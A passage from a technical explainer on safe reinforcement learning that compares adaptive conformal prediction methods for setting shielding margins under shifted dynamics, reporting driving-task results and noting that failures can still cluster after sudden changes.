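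In a simpler driving task, the team randomly changed the car's speed and steering after training. ACoFi reduced unsafe steps per run of about 600 steps from 3.4 to 2.4 when both varied, and from 4.8 to 1.7 when only the steering varied. The gains are modest, but the network was not trained on these conditions, and a margin calibrated once in advance would have had no guarantee under them.

Comparing predictions with the measured next state avoids checking a network against itself. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) uses adaptive conformal prediction to find a distance $\Gamma_t$ that should contain the true next state with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the clearance from danger changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states, a margin of $L\Gamma_t$ covers the model's error. The proof by Hu and colleagues lacks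 a measured distance like $\Gamma_t$, though $\Gamma_t$ holds with the stated probability, not always. *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2025) instead calibrates the uncertainty of the barrier condition itself, using dynamics learned with approximate Gaussian processes.

The shielding proof assumes that the failure rate stays close to $\delta$. The adaptive rule ensures this only on average over a long run, so failures can still cluster. After a sudden change in the plant, the margin widens only once the first predictions have failed, and a server hall may have overheated by then.
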